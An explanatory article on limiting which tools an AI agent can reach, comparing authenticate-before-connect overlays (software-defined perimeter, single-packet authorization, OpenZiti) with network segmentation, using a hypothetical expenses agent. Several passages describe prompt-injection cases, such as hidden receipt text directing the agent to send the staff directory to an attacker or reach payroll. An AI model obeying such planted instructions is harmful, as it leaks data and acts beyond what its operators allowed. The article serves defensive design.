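# Authenticate-before-connect and network segmentation as ways to control which tools an AI agent can reach

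## How an agent reaches a tool, and where access can be refused

Access control for AI agents limits which tools and services an agent can reach and what it can do with them. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up a customer, sending an email or changing a database entry, and the surrounding software carries them out. Many of these actions happen on another machine, so the agent has to open a network connection. The people who run the network or the service can refuse the agent access at several points along the way, and engineers disagree about which point is best.

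South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, notes that an agent looks to a service much like any other client program but forms its requests differently. A conventional client acts on button clicks and form entries, which leave little doubt about what the user wanted, whereas an agent works out its requests at run time from loosely worded instructions, email threads or scanned documents. Its operator therefore cannot list in advance every call the agent will attempt, and must instead decide what it will be able to reach.

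A tool is a function that the model can ask for by name, and a tool call is one such request. A tool is often built on an ordinary web interface that existed before agents did, and adds a description and a list of inputs that a language model can read. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, standardises how agents find and call tools. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard. A tool server is a program that offers tools through MCP. On the agent's side, the host is the application that runs the model, and the client is the part of the host that handles the protocol.

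Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client sends a `tools/list` request and receives the name, description and input format of each available tool. The model picks one, such as `get_weather`, and supplies the arguments, such as a city. The client then sends a `tools/call` request and returns the result to the model. Ordinary software, not the model, therefore opens the connection. The specification also recommends that a person always be able to deny a call before it is sent. That person could refuse access without any network control, but no one is there to do so when an agent runs unattended.

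### A local process or a remote service

MCP has two standard ways of carrying these messages. In the local one, defined in Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client starts the tool server as a subprocess on its own machine, writes requests to the subprocess's standard input and reads replies from its standard output. *Using Containers to Secure Your MCP Infrastructure*, from the security vendor Trend Micro, recommends this mode because a server that opens no TCP port exposes nothing on the network. However, the call also never passes through a firewall. If the local tool server then queries a company database, it opens a separate connection, which appears on the network as coming from the agent's machine.

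Clients reach remote tool servers over Streamable HTTP. The server runs as an independent process at a single web address, and the client sends each message there as a separate HTTP request. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that a local server shares the trust boundary of the application that started it, while a remote server must handle all the access control that a conventional web application does.

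Some servers fall in between, because developers often run an HTTP tool server on their own laptop. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) recommends that such a server listen only on 127.0.0.1, which other machines cannot reach, and not on 0.0.0.0, which means every network interface. This one setting can determine whether the whole office can call the tool. A server that listens only on 127.0.0.1 still needs to check where requests originate, since a hostile website can point its own domain name at that address and have the visitor's browser make the call (an attack known as DNS rebinding).

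### A network with one agent on it

Authentication establishes who a caller is, and authorisation decides what that caller may do. Inbound connections are those that others open to a machine or network, and outbound connections are those it opens to others, so a tool call is outbound for the agent and inbound for the tool server. On a flat network, any machine can open a connection to any other. Zero trust is the principle that being inside the network gives a caller no privileges, and that every request needs its own authentication and authorisation.

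A hypothetical company has 60 internal services and runs an expenses agent that reads receipts, matches them to employees and posts approved claims to the accounts. Twelve of the services are in the agent's subnet, a block of neighbouring network addresses. The agent needs three of those 12: a receipt store, a staff directory and the accounts ledger, each behind a remote tool server. It also needs two services on the public internet: a currency API for exchange rates and its language model provider's API, without which it cannot choose a next step.

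That makes five destinations. On a flat network, the agent can reach all 60 internal services, 57 of which are unrelated to expenses. The company's rules for outbound traffic separately determine whether it can also reach the rest of the internet.

### One remote call, stage by stage

Suppose the agent needs to post a claim to the ledger. The client first asks a DNS server for the numeric address that matches the ledger's name. If the DNS server has no record of that name, or withholds it from this caller, the client gets an error indicating that the host does not exist. The caller has then learned nothing about the ledger and has been able to attack only the DNS server. This is a weak barrier, because a caller can skip the lookup if it already has the address from an old configuration file or finds it by trying nearby addresses one by one.

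Next, the packets need a route to the ledger's machine. A router or firewall on the way can discard them before any software on that machine has handled anything the caller sent. It may also send back a message that the destination is unreachable, from which the caller learns that some device on the path is answering, and sometimes that a rule forbids the traffic. The caller learns less if no reply comes, since a blocked machine and one that is switched off look the same from outside.

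The first packet to test the route is normally also the first step of the TCP handshake. The caller sends a segment called a SYN, the server acknowledges it, and the caller acknowledges in turn. Under the current standard, the RFC Editor's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, the attempt can fail because repeated SYNs bring no answer, or because a reset or a "port unreachable" message comes back. A reset usually arrives at once and reaches the program as "connection refused". It suggests a live machine with nothing listening on that port, which is useful to somebody mapping the network. Failure takes longer when no answer comes, because the standard requires the caller's system to be able to keep retrying for at least three minutes, though the program may give up sooner. A legitimate but misconfigured agent waits out the same timeout as an intruder and gets no explanation for the failure.

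If the handshake succeeds, the caller knows that a service is running at that address and port. It can repeat this to map all 60 services. It can also try to exhaust the server's resources with half-finished connections.

TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, comes next. Ordinarily, only the server proves its identity, by presenting a certificate. Under mutual TLS, the server also requires a certificate from the caller and refuses anyone without an acceptable one. A refused caller receives a TLS alert and the connection closes. By then, the caller has usually seen the server's certificate, which may list host names, and exchanged several messages with the server's TLS library. Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL library made public in 2014, let callers without credentials read memory from servers running a vulnerable version.

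Without mutual TLS, the caller now has an encrypted connection before anyone has verified its identity. TechTarget's *How software-defined perimeter authentication ups security* calls this order connect-then-authenticate, and it is how TCP/IP, the internet's basic pair of protocols, works by default.

A server usually checks a client's identity through an access token, a string that an authorisation server has issued to the client and that the client attaches to every request. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specifies that a server refuses a missing, invalid or expired token with HTTP status 401. If the request had no token, the reply includes the address of a document that identifies the authorisation server, and it should also name the permissions, or scopes, that the request needs. A valid token with too little permission brings status 403, again with the missing scope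 named. These replies help a legitimate client learn where to apply for the right token and what to ask for, though a user may still have to approve the request in a browser. An attacker who reads the same reply to a request without a token learns that this is an MCP server, where the company issues its tokens, and which permissions would be worth stealing. By then, the server's HTTP code and token-checking code have also processed whatever the attacker sent.

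The token stage may be missing, because authorisation is optional in MCP. Zhou and colleagues collected candidate servers from search engines that index internet-connected machines, probed each one, and confirmed 7,973 live remote MCP servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) exposed their tools with no authentication. The researchers examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, so the harm is smaller than the share suggests. However, one was an internal customer-records system that let anyone who could connect query more than 5,000 records. The sample contains only servers visible from the public internet, so it doesn't show how common missing authentication is on tool servers inside a company network like the one above, where developers may feel they have less reason to add a check.

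The tool's name and its arguments come last. Since the revision of July 2026, the protocol has had no opening handshake or session, and every request carries what the server needs to interpret it. According to the release announcement from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, the tool's name now also travels in an HTTP header so that an intermediary can authorise a call without reading the body. A caller could name a harmless tool in the header and call a different one in the body, so a server that reads the body must compare the two and reject a mismatch with status 400.

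Refusals at this stage give the caller the most information. A call to a nonexistent tool returns an "unknown tool" error. A call with a bad argument returns a result marked as an error, with a plain-language explanation. The Model Context Protocol specification advises clients to pass that explanation to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. The server can reveal less by listing only the tools that the caller's token permits. A caller that gets this far has reached the tool's own code, and the NSA cites cases in which attackers ran arbitrary commands by putting them into unsanitised tool parameters.

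But a refusal can depend on what the agent is trying to do only at this stage. A firewall that filters by address and port cannot distinguish a claim for 40 euros from one for 40,000, or reading the ledger from writing to it. Refusing later gives the defender more information on which to base the decision, but it also gives the caller more information and more code to attack.

### Protecting the tool and confining the agent

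Discussions of agent security often conflate protecting a tool from unauthorised callers with limiting what an agent can reach, though the two need different controls. NSA's guidance covers both without distinguishing them. Its advice to scan the local network for MCP servers that accept callers without a login helps protect tools. It also advises sending connections bound for external services through a filtering proxy that permits specific addresses, and denying MCP processes access to any internal network they do not need. Both of these measures limit what an agent can reach.

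Suppose the expenses agent's receipt store, directory and ledger all require a valid token and check it properly. An intruder on a colleague's laptop, without a token, can no longer post claims. But a receipt could contain hidden text instructing the agent to send the staff directory to an attacker's web address. The token checks cannot block that transfer, because each tool can refuse only requests made to itself, and the attacker's server will accept whatever arrives. To stop the agent, the company needs a control on the agent's outbound connections, in a place the agent cannot alter or bypass.

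In the reverse case, the company restricts the agent's outbound traffic to its five destinations but leaves the ledger without authentication. The agent can no longer send the directory to the attacker's address, but every other machine on the flat network can still write to the accounts. A control can serve both aims if it governs both ends of the connection, but anyone who recommends one for the first aim still has to show that it meets the second.

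There are three main views on where to refuse an agent access to a tool. Supporters of authenticate-before-connect argue that a caller should prove its identity and obtain authorisation before it has any network path to the tool server, typically across an overlay, a virtual network whose paths software creates on demand. Supporters of network segmentation would divide a company's network into zones, as small as a single workload where necessary, and filter traffic between them so that an agent can connect only to the services its work requires. Supporters of post-connection checking would let the caller connect and leave the decision to the tool server or a gateway in front of it, which can judge each request by its sender, the tool it names and its arguments.

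## The case for authenticating before connecting

Authenticate-before-connect is older than AI agents. On the classified networks of the US Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, every server sits behind a gateway appliance, and users must log in to the appliance before they can see the servers they are allowed to use. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit, designed the software-defined perimeter (SDP) so that ordinary companies could also require users to log in first, but without the appliance. It published the first version, *SDP Specification v1.0*, on 30 April 2014 with a request for comments.

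In a software-defined perimeter (SDP), the initiating host is the machine that requests access. The accepting host either runs the service or stands in front of it as a gateway. A controller holds the policy on which callers may use which services. In the review draft of the Cloud Security Alliance's *Software-Defined Perimeter (SDP) Specification 2.0* (2021), the initiating host first authenticates to the controller. The controller then determines which accepting hosts it may connect to, tells those hosts to expect a connection from it, and sends it the list. Each accepting host ignores any caller that hasn't sent a packet proving its right to connect, so the initiating host sends this packet before the two set up a mutual TLS connection.

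The Cloud Security Alliance (2022) released the finished version 2.0 of its SDP specification on 10 March 2022. The original contained little about access policies, enrolling users and devices, or callers that are not people. Version 2.0 calls these callers "non-person entities" and includes servers, devices and software applications among them. An AI agent fits the category, though the example in the draft is a remote water meter. The two lead authors, Juanita Koilpillai of Waverley Labs and Jason Garbis of Appgate, both worked for companies that had their own SDP software.

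The third main document is the *SDP Architecture Guide v3*, which the Cloud Security Alliance published on 8 May 2026. *Software-Defined Perimeter* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025), the notice for its review draft, announced a wider scope that included mixed cloud and on-premises networks, mobile devices, connected appliances and industrial equipment. *Deep Dive into the Software-Defined Perimeter (SDP) Guide v3* (Griffiths, 2026) is the public summary of the finished guide. Griffiths is Head of Strategic Sales at NetFoundry, which sells an overlay built on these principles, so this is also a vendor's account. According to Griffiths, earlier guidance mostly dealt with people reaching company servers and presented SDP as a safer replacement for a virtual private network (VPN). The new guide applies the same principle to connections between workloads, and between agents and tools.

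### Single-packet authorization

In single-packet authorization (SPA), a caller proves its right to connect with one packet. Its developers wanted to hide SSH, the service administrators use to log in to machines remotely. An earlier method, port knocking, had the caller try a secret series of closed ports. A program monitoring the firewall opened the real port when it detected the right series. *Single packet authorization with fwknop* (Rash, 2006) describes two problems with this method. A port number holds only two bytes, so one 128-bit encrypted block took eight packets, and with half a second between packets to keep them in order, the knock lasted four seconds. An attacker could also spoil the knock by forging one extra packet from the caller's address. Rash's free program, fwknop, puts the whole request into the body of a single packet.

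Before any request, the server's firewall discards everything that strangers send to the SSH port, so a connection attempt gets no answer, not even a reset. The fwknop server monitors another port, 62201 by default, for requests. These arrive over UDP, a protocol that sends packets without first setting up a connection, and the server never acknowledges them. In the demonstration in *fwknop Quick Start*, a scan marks the SSH port as "filtered", the usual result when a firewall drops the probe. The scan also reports that the machine is up, because SPA hides only the SSH service.

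The caller then builds a request packet. In fwknop, this contains 16 bytes of random data, the user's name, the time, the program's version, the type of request and the access requested, such as TCP port 22 for the address 1.1.1.1, followed by a digest, or short fingerprint, of these fields. The caller encrypts everything with a key it shares with the server and adds an HMAC, a checksum that only a holder of a second shared key can compute. The SDP 2.0 draft uses a similar format, plus a one-time password derived from a shared secret. Both formats put the caller's address inside the protected part of the packet because someone along the route could alter the address in the outer header.

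The server can check an HMAC with very little computation and drops any packet that fails, which helps it withstand a flood of invalid packets. If the HMAC is correct, the server decrypts the request and looks up whether the caller is allowed the requested access.

An eavesdropper might record a valid packet and send it again. Each genuine packet contains random data that makes it unique, so the server can keep a digest of every packet it accepts and ignore repeats. When Rash resent a captured packet, the server logged it and did nothing else. An attacker could also intercept a packet before it arrives and send it later. The server would have no earlier copy to compare, but the timestamp limits how long the packet can be used. The SDP draft suggests that a packet stay valid for 15 to 30 seconds, and Appgate lists the timestamp, the HMAC and a random number among the additions in version 2.0.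 Timestamps require the clocks at both ends to roughly agree, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Stealth Mode SDP for Zero Trust Network Infrastructure* (2026) warns that clock drift can cause a server to reject legitimate requests.

If the request passes, fwknop adds a firewall rule that lets 1.1.1.1 reach the SSH port, and deletes the rule 30 seconds later. During those 30 seconds, the caller connects and logs in to SSH as usual. The firewall tracks open connections and lets this one continue after the rule is deleted, but any new connection after that needs a new packet.

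The firewall rule identifies only an address, which many machines may share. On a typical home or office network, the router rewrites outgoing traffic so that every machine appears on the internet under one public address (network address translation, or NAT). Rash pointed out in 2006 that an attacker on the caller's own network could replay the packet and arrive from the right address, and gave this as a reason to block replays. But blocking replays does not stop other machines behind the same router from connecting during the 30 seconds when the port is open, because they don't need to send an SPA packet. The intruder must still get past the SSH login, or past mutual TLS in an SDP, but can now attack the software that performs that check. This is more likely to matter with agents, because an operator may run many of them on one host or behind one cloud gateway, where a hijacked agent has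 the same public address as a trustworthy one. Appgate's *Inside ZTNA* promotes the company's own mix of TCP and UDP packets partly as protection for users behind NAT.

A server that takes SPA packets over TCP must accept a connection from anyone before it can read the packet, so a scanner will find an open port. CSA's draft therefore attributes the full benefit only to SPA over UDP.

### The Network-Infrastructure Hiding Protocol

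An SPA server never replies, so the client can't tell whether the server has accepted its packet and has to keep trying the port until it gets through or gives up. In the usual design, the machine that guards the service also does the cryptographic checks, which makes it harder to spread the load when many clients connect at once. CSA's proposed successor to SPA, the Network-Infrastructure Hiding Protocol (NHP), moves the checks to a separate server, which tells the client when they succeed.

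*Network-Infrastructure Hiding Protocol* (Chen, 2026) specifies the exchange. The caller's software sends an NHP server an encrypted "knock" that identifies the user and device and lists the requested resources. (Chen calls this software the NHP-Agent, but the name does not refer to AI agents.) The server requests a decision from the company's identity or policy system. If access is approved, the server instructs an access controller, a component near the service that normally discards all traffic, to open a path from the caller's address and port until a set time. After the access controller confirms, the server sends the caller a token, the address to use and the expiry time. The caller then presents the token to the access controller and connects.

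The token reduces the risk that a shared address creates in SPA, since a neighbour behind the same router would have the right address but no token. NHP can also hide the service's real address, which the caller does not need until its knock has succeeded. Cloud Security Alliance's *Why Zero Trust Needs to Start at the Session Layer* (2026) describes a setup in which even the domain name resolves only after authentication. But a caller that fails still gets no reply, so the operator of a misconfigured agent learns no more from NHP than from a firewall that drops packets.

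NHP also creates new things to protect. CSA favours identity-based cryptography, in which a central generator issues each client's private key. The company then doesn't need a full certificate system, but the generator can access all the private keys, and so could an attacker who took it over. The NHP server must also stay available, or nobody new can connect. CSA acknowledges that the application still needs its own controls after the protocol lets a caller in.

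The NHP specification is an individual draft, not an internet standard. Chen submitted it on 23 April 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft was not in any of the streams through which such documents become official publications, and it was due to expire on 25 October 2026.

Related work at the IETF was also at an early stage that spring. Interested engineers held a side meeting on zero-trust protocols in Shenzhen on 19 March, and the programme in IETF's *Call for Presentations* includes a talk by Griffiths on gaps in existing protocols. On 17 April, the IETF opened a mailing list for the subject, called ztcpp, outside any working group. Griffiths and Aijun Wang wrote 11 of the first 15 messages in the IETF archive, and several of the 15 were about a possible charter. A November draft, *Zero trust standards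 in IETF* (2025), aimed only to start a discussion about whether the IETF should take up such work. Liu (2026), in *Zero trust standards in IETF*, was still setting out use cases in May. A company that wants authenticate-before-connect therefore has to choose a particular product or open-source project, and usually needs its software at both ends of the connection.

### A connection through OpenZiti

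OpenZiti is an open-source overlay network whose inventors founded NetFoundry. Single-packet authorization (SPA) and the Network-infrastructure Hiding Protocol (NHP) briefly open a path to the service. In OpenZiti, the service instead makes an outbound connection to the overlay, and callers reach it through that connection.

The first step is enrolment. An administrator registers each caller and each service host as an identity and typically gives it a one-time token, which the machine's software exchanges for a certificate. According to NetFoundry's *Key Concepts*, the certificate is used to authenticate the identity and set up encrypted channels.

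The administrator then decides what each identity may do. A dial policy lets an identity connect to a named service, and a bind policy lets it host one. Bind policies protect callers, because without them any enrolled machine could present itself as the accounts ledger and collect the claims that agents send. Both kinds of policy refer to identities and services by name or label, so they still apply when a machine's address changes.

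When the ledger starts, hosting software in or beside it connects outward to one or more of the overlay's routers. It sends them a request to create a terminator, a record of how to reach the ledger through that connection. The overlay removes the record when the connection ends. The ledger never has to accept a new connection from the network, so its firewall can refuse all inbound connections. Replies still get through because a firewall ordinarily allows them on a connection that an inside machine opened.

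NetFoundry's *Data flow explainer* gives the order of events on the caller's side. For the expenses agent posting a claim, it would run like this:

1. The agent's client software authenticates to the controller and receives an API session, a general proof that it has logged in. The controller tells the routers about the new session.
2. The software asks the controller for a session for the ledger in particular. The controller checks that the agent's identity may dial the ledger, then returns a token and a list of edge routers, the routers that accept connections from clients.
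3. The software connects to these edge routers over mutual TLS, shows them its API session and picks the fastest.
4. It sends that router a dial request for the ledger, along with the token from step 2. The router asks the controller to create a circuit.
5. The controller chooses the cheapest path, taking account of the delay on each link and the load at each terminator. It updates the routers along the path and instructs the last one to dial the ledger.
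6. The circuit is complete, and the agent's software can send the tool call.

Suppose that a misleading instruction leads the agent to try to reach the payroll system, for which it has no dial policy. The controller refuses at step 2 and issues no session, so the routers build no circuit and the payroll server receives nothing. On a flat network, the payroll server would have had to reject the request itself.

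If an administrator revokes the agent's access to the ledger, OpenZiti closes connections that are already open, whereas an SSH session under fwknop stays open after the rule that admitted it is gone.

The software at the two ends of a circuit encrypts the traffic, so the routers in between cannot read it. This protects the data if somebody takes over a router, but a company that wants to inspect tool calls must do so at one of the ends.

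### What happens before the connection

"Before connect" means before the caller has any path to the service. The agent still opens ordinary TCP and TLS connections to the controller and then to an edge router, and each has to accept the agent's packets before it can authenticate the agent. But the agent cannot send any data to the ledger through the overlay until the controller approves the request.

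Some part of the overlay therefore has to accept traffic from senders it has not yet authenticated. NetFoundry's example network has two routers on the public internet. Routers inside private networks can avoid this exposure because they only connect outward, but clients elsewhere need to reach a router and the controller. Griffiths's claim of zero inbound firewall ports applies to the protected resources. Similarly, NetFoundry (2026) announces gateways for tool servers and language models and describes the components as invisible to the public internet and to internal networks, but those gateways are clients of routers that are visible.

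An SDP in CSA's sense also puts SPA in front of the controller, so a scanner gets no answer from the controller either. A program must still read each packet from an unknown sender to check whether it is genuine. That program is much smaller than a web server with a TLS library, a login page and a tool behind it, so an attacker has less code to target.

Authenticating before connecting leaves strangers fewer programs to attack. They can reach only a controller and a handful of routers, instead of dozens of internal services written by different teams and patched on different schedules. The company can patch the controller and routers first and watch them closely, though a flaw in one of them could expose much of what lies behind it.

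How well a tool server is hidden also depends on where the hosting software runs. A developer can build that software into the server with OpenZiti's software development kit (SDK), which leaves the server with no listening port. An existing server that nobody wants to modify needs a separate program, called a tunneler, to pass traffic to it. If the tunneler runs on the same machine, the server can listen on 127.0.0.1 alone. If the tunneler runs elsewhere on the subnet, the server must keep a port open on the local network, and other machines on that network can reach the port without going through the overlay.

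### Why advocates want reachability to depend on identity

Griffiths's central claim is that "reachability itself becomes part of the attack surface". Any service that strangers can find and probe is at risk from the moment somebody discovers a flaw in it until the company installs the fix. AI has shortened the time attackers need, while patching, firewall changes and approvals still happen at human speed. CSA's NHP publication cites research in which AI systems wrote working exploits for newly published vulnerabilities in 10 to 15 minutes, at about a dollar each. No company can patch everything that quickly, but it has more time if strangers have no path to the service.

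Griffiths adds that better login checks cannot solve this problem, because attackers can exploit some flaws before they reach the login. Chen's example is Heartbleed, the OpenSSL bug that callers could exploit without credentials. On an overlay, only callers with permission to dial the ledger could reach the same bug in its TLS library. This part of the argument follows from the order in which TCP and TLS work, so it would hold even if attackers had no AI.

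If a company scans its network and then writes rules for what it finds, every service the scan misses stays exposed, and an attacker may find it. Griffiths would instead have the company refuse all connections by default and create access only where a policy calls for it. This approach still involves discovery, since the guide's five-step method for adopting SDP includes recording live traffic to learn who connects to what. If the recording misses a legitimate connection, an employee's program stops working and somebody complains, but the mistake doesn't expose a service. This benefit extends only to machines that can be reached solely through the overlay. A tool server that a developer quietly starts on the ordinary network, outside the overlay, remains open to its neighbours.

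Griffiths calls the two approaches topology-defined and connection-defined segmentation. Topology-defined segmentation uses the network's layout (its subnets, zones, routes and firewalls) to define which parts may exchange traffic. Connection-defined segmentation specifies whether a particular identity may open a connection to a particular service, and under what conditions. At the company with the expenses agent, a zone drawn around the agent's subnet would let it reach all 12 services there, while a connection-defined policy would allow only the three it needs. Griffiths objects that topology-defined controls tend to leave "ambient reachability" inside each approved zone, meaning access that a machine has because of its location and not because anyone decided to grant it.

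The strength of this objection depends on the size of the zones, which can be as small as one workload. Griffiths also does not ask companies to abandon zones. In September 2026, CSA published guidance on microsegmentation from a group that he led with Michael Roza. According to NetFoundry's *CSA Publishes New Zero Trust Microsegmentation Guidance*, the group treats the two models as complementary. Connection-defined controls prevent unneeded paths from existing, and topology-defined controls contain an attacker who has taken over a system, a credential or an authorised session. This gives network zones a larger role than the May summary, which presents them mainly as a source of delay and extra work.

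Griffiths thinks agents strengthen the case because controls based on addresses don't suit them well. An agent may start on whichever machine has room, share that machine with others and finish within seconds. Its address is therefore a poor guide to what it is or whom it works for, but a certificate can still identify it. With address-based controls, every new agent or workflow may also require another firewall change and approval, which Griffiths calls a "connectivity tax".

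NetFoundry also compares agents without strict containment to "autonomous, social-engineered superusers". A stranger's text can influence which services an agent tries to call, but the agent can't reach a service it has no path to, however persuasive the text is. This is probably the strongest reason to apply the design to agents in particular, because the protection works even if nobody can tell that the agent has gone wrong.

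Griffiths also describes policies that take account of an agent's role, the tool's capability, the data's sensitivity and the user's intent. A controller can verify a role if the administrator has tied it to the agent's identity. Intent is harder to verify because the controller decides whether to create a circuit before the agent sends the tool call, so it has to rely on what another component reports about the agent's purpose. Once the circuit exists, the controller does not see the tool calls that pass through it. Griffiths says that controllers under the new guide can detect when an agent's condition changes and cut stale sessions within seconds, which limits the damage if a component detects the change.

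All of these arguments rest on SDP's design. Griffiths does not compare breaches at organisations with and without SDP, and many of the people who write about SDP work for companies that sell it. Anyone can check what a stranger can reach by running a port scanner, so that part of the case doesn't need breach data. The claim that identity-based policies take less effort to maintain than firewall rules is empirical, and a vendor's word is weak support for it.

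### The expenses agent on an overlay

To move the expenses agent to an overlay like OpenZiti, the company enrols the agent and writes dial policies for the receipt store, the staff directory and the ledger. It also enrols the hosts of those three tool servers, each with a bind policy for its own service. The agent can then reach three internal services. If the overlay has one controller and two edge routers, the agent's machine can open direct connections to those three entry points. On the flat network, it could open a connection to any of 60 services.

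The company gets this result only if it also deals with the other 57 services. Moving just the three behind the overlay protects them from the rest of the network, but the agent's machine keeps its ordinary network connection. The agent can therefore still reach all 60 services, three through the overlay and 57 through the ordinary network. The company could put all 60 behind the overlay, which may take years if some are old. It would be faster to block the agent's machine from every internal address except the controller and the edge routers, but that is a rule about where traffic may flow, the kind Griffiths calls topology-defined.

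The three tool servers are also in the agent's own subnet. If the company runs one tunneler for the whole subnet to save effort, the ledger must keep listening for connections from the tunneler's machine, and the agent can connect to the ledger directly unless a firewall blocks it. The dial policy controls all access to the ledger only if the hosting software runs on the ledger's own machine or inside the ledger.

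The currency API and the model provider stay on the public internet, and the agent still uses an ordinary outbound route to reach them.

With those pieces in place, an intruder on a colleague's laptop who has no enrolled identity can find the controller and the edge routers but not the ledger, even if the ledger's developer forgot to require an access token. An intruder who steals the agent's private key can reach only the agent's three services, until somebody notices and revokes the identity. Hidden instructions in a receipt can no longer send the agent to the payroll system, but they can still lead it to read through the staff directory or post a false claim to the ledger. The controller would approve both connections because the agent has permission to dial both services.

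## The case for network segmentation

The company that moved the expenses agent to an overlay still needed a firewall rule to stop the agent's machine from reaching other internal addresses. The firewall enforces this rule without checking the agent's identity. Supporters of network segmentation would rely mainly on rules like this to control which tools an agent can reach.

The main purpose of segmentation is to limit lateral movement, in which an intruder who has taken over one system spreads to others reachable from it. How tightly a filter confines an agent depends on what its rules match and where it sits in the network. It has no effect on traffic that bypasses it.

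### Subnets and VLANs

The oldest kind of segmentation groups machines by address. A company gives each department or function its own subnet, often on its own virtual local area network (VLAN). Switches keep VLAN traffic separate even when the machines share cables, so a packet from one VLAN to another has to go through a router or firewall. That device compares the packet's source and destination addresses, protocol and port with a list of rules, most of which cover whole ranges of addresses. One rule might let every office laptop reach every server on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.

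Packets between two machines in the same subnet normally go through a switch and don't reach the firewall at the subnet's edge. The expenses agent shares a subnet with its three tool servers, so the firewall doesn't handle its calls to them. The firewall also can't stop the agent from connecting to the nine neighbouring services that have nothing to do with expenses.

*Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), calls these large zones macrosegments. Its example is a data centre with all its servers in one segment, where any compromised device in the organisation could reach every server. Some companies have even less segmentation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that a smaller firm may keep all its workstations and servers on one local network or a couple of VLANs.

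### Security groups in the cloud

Cloud providers filter traffic at each machine. On Amazon Web Services, a security group is a set of rules applied to the traffic entering and leaving every resource in the group. Two virtual machines in the same subnet can have different rules, and the rules also cover traffic between them.

A rule can specify a range of addresses or, according to AWS's *Security group rules*, another security group. In an example from Binadox's *aws security groups best practices*, a database accepts connections on port 3306 only from the web servers' group. When the company adds a web server to that group, the rule covers the new server without anyone entering its address. These references work only within one of the customer's private networks or between networks that the customer has linked, so a rule for a currency API on the public internet has to use an address range.

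Default settings can leave tool servers open to each other. According to AWS's *Default security groups for your VPCs*, a machine started without a specified security group joins the default one, and Binadox notes that members of that group accept all traffic from each other. If a team starts a dozen tool servers this way, they form a small flat network in which each server accepts traffic from all the others.

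### Kubernetes network policies

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs in containers across a cluster of machines. It starts containers in units called pods and sorts the pods into namespaces. Pod addresses change unpredictably, so a network policy usually selects pods by namespace or by labels, short tags such as `role=db`. The policy identifies machines outside the cluster by address range, and it can also restrict the port.

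Under Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a pod may exchange traffic with anything until a policy selects it. An administrator can reverse this default with a policy that selects every pod in a namespace and allows nothing, then add policies for the connections each pod needs. Policies can only add permissions, so none can cancel what another allows. If policies restrict both ends of a connection between two pods, both ends must allow it. An administrator can therefore limit what the agent can reach with an outbound policy and protect the ledger with an inbound one.

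Kubernetes leaves enforcement to the network plugin, the component that connects the pods. If the plugin doesn't support network policies, the cluster still accepts them, but they have no effect. The policy system can't log blocked connections, so an administrator may discover the problem only by testing. One extra hyphen in a policy file can also widen access from pods labelled `client` in Alice's namespaces to every pod in Alice's namespaces, plus every pod labelled `client` in the policy's own namespace.

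Even a correct policy leaves some things reachable. A pod can always exchange traffic with the node it runs on, and a policy cannot block the agent from a tool server in the same pod. The rules work on addresses and ports, and cannot match anything in TLS. The label also doesn't prove identity, because anyone with permission to create pods in a namespace can give a pod whatever label the ledger's policy accepts.

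### Microsegmentation by workload and process

Microsegmentation puts a boundary around each workload, such as a single program, container or virtual machine. A company can do this with security groups or Kubernetes policies if it writes separate rules for each workload. Commercial products extend the method to ordinary servers. *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (Basta, Ikram and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical design, in which a central manager sends rules to a software firewall on each workload. Machine learning helps write these rules and apply them to similar workloads. The firewalls still match traffic only by address, protocol and port.

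Some products can also apply rules based on which program opens the connection. *Using Microsegmentation to Contain Autonomous AI Agents* (Abrams, 2026) describes an Akamai product that ties each rule to a cryptographic identity for the process, so it can tell an authorised database client from another program on the same machine that tries to use the same port.

Network rules for individual processes could help with agents. Suppose hidden instructions in a receipt lead the expenses agent to run a command-line program that makes its own connection to the ledger. A rule for the whole machine would allow the connection, but a rule that allows only the agent's usual client process would refuse it. A local tool server could also have its own rules, even though its traffic comes from the same address as the agent's. However, if the agent posts a false expense claim through its usual client, the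 rule allows it because the connection comes from the approved process.

CISA notes that host-based enforcement requires software on every machine, which may not work on appliances, industrial equipment or old systems. Where a company can install the software, the boundary contains only the process and whatever the rules allow it to contact.

### How far fine segmentation differs from authenticate-before-connect

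A subnet firewall filters traffic by address and leaves every neighbour in the subnet open, while an overlay grants access by identity and opens only named services. Microsegmentation is much closer to an overlay, since it also allows only named services and can take identity into account.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-207, describes three ways to put zero trust into practice. An organisation can base its policies mainly on callers' identities, place gateways around individual resources or small groups of them (microsegmentation), or have a controller reconfigure the network after each access decision (the software-defined perimeter). It can rely mainly on any one of these, but a full solution includes elements of all three. In the identity-based approach, every device may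 get basic network access and the check happens at the resource, which is close to post-connection checking.

For microsegmentation, Rose and colleagues expect the gateway to grant access one request at a time and to shield the resource from discovery and unauthorised use. They say this approach needs an identity programme to work fully. An organisation can build some of it from simple packet filters, but Rose and colleagues consider that a very poor choice because the filters are costly to administer and slow to change.

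CISA's guidance, published on 29 July 2025, also goes well beyond address ranges and describes something very close to authenticate-before-connect. An enforcement point next to the resource passes each request to a decision point, which can check the caller's identity, location and device health, as well as the time of day. The enforcement point then opens or refuses the connection, and the system periodically checks whether access is still justified.

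An overlay still differs from label-based segmentation in that the caller's software must prove to the controller that it holds a private key before a path to the service exists. Under label-based segmentation, the caller proves nothing because an administrator or an automated system has already vouched for it by attaching a label. The filter applies that decision to every packet from the workload.

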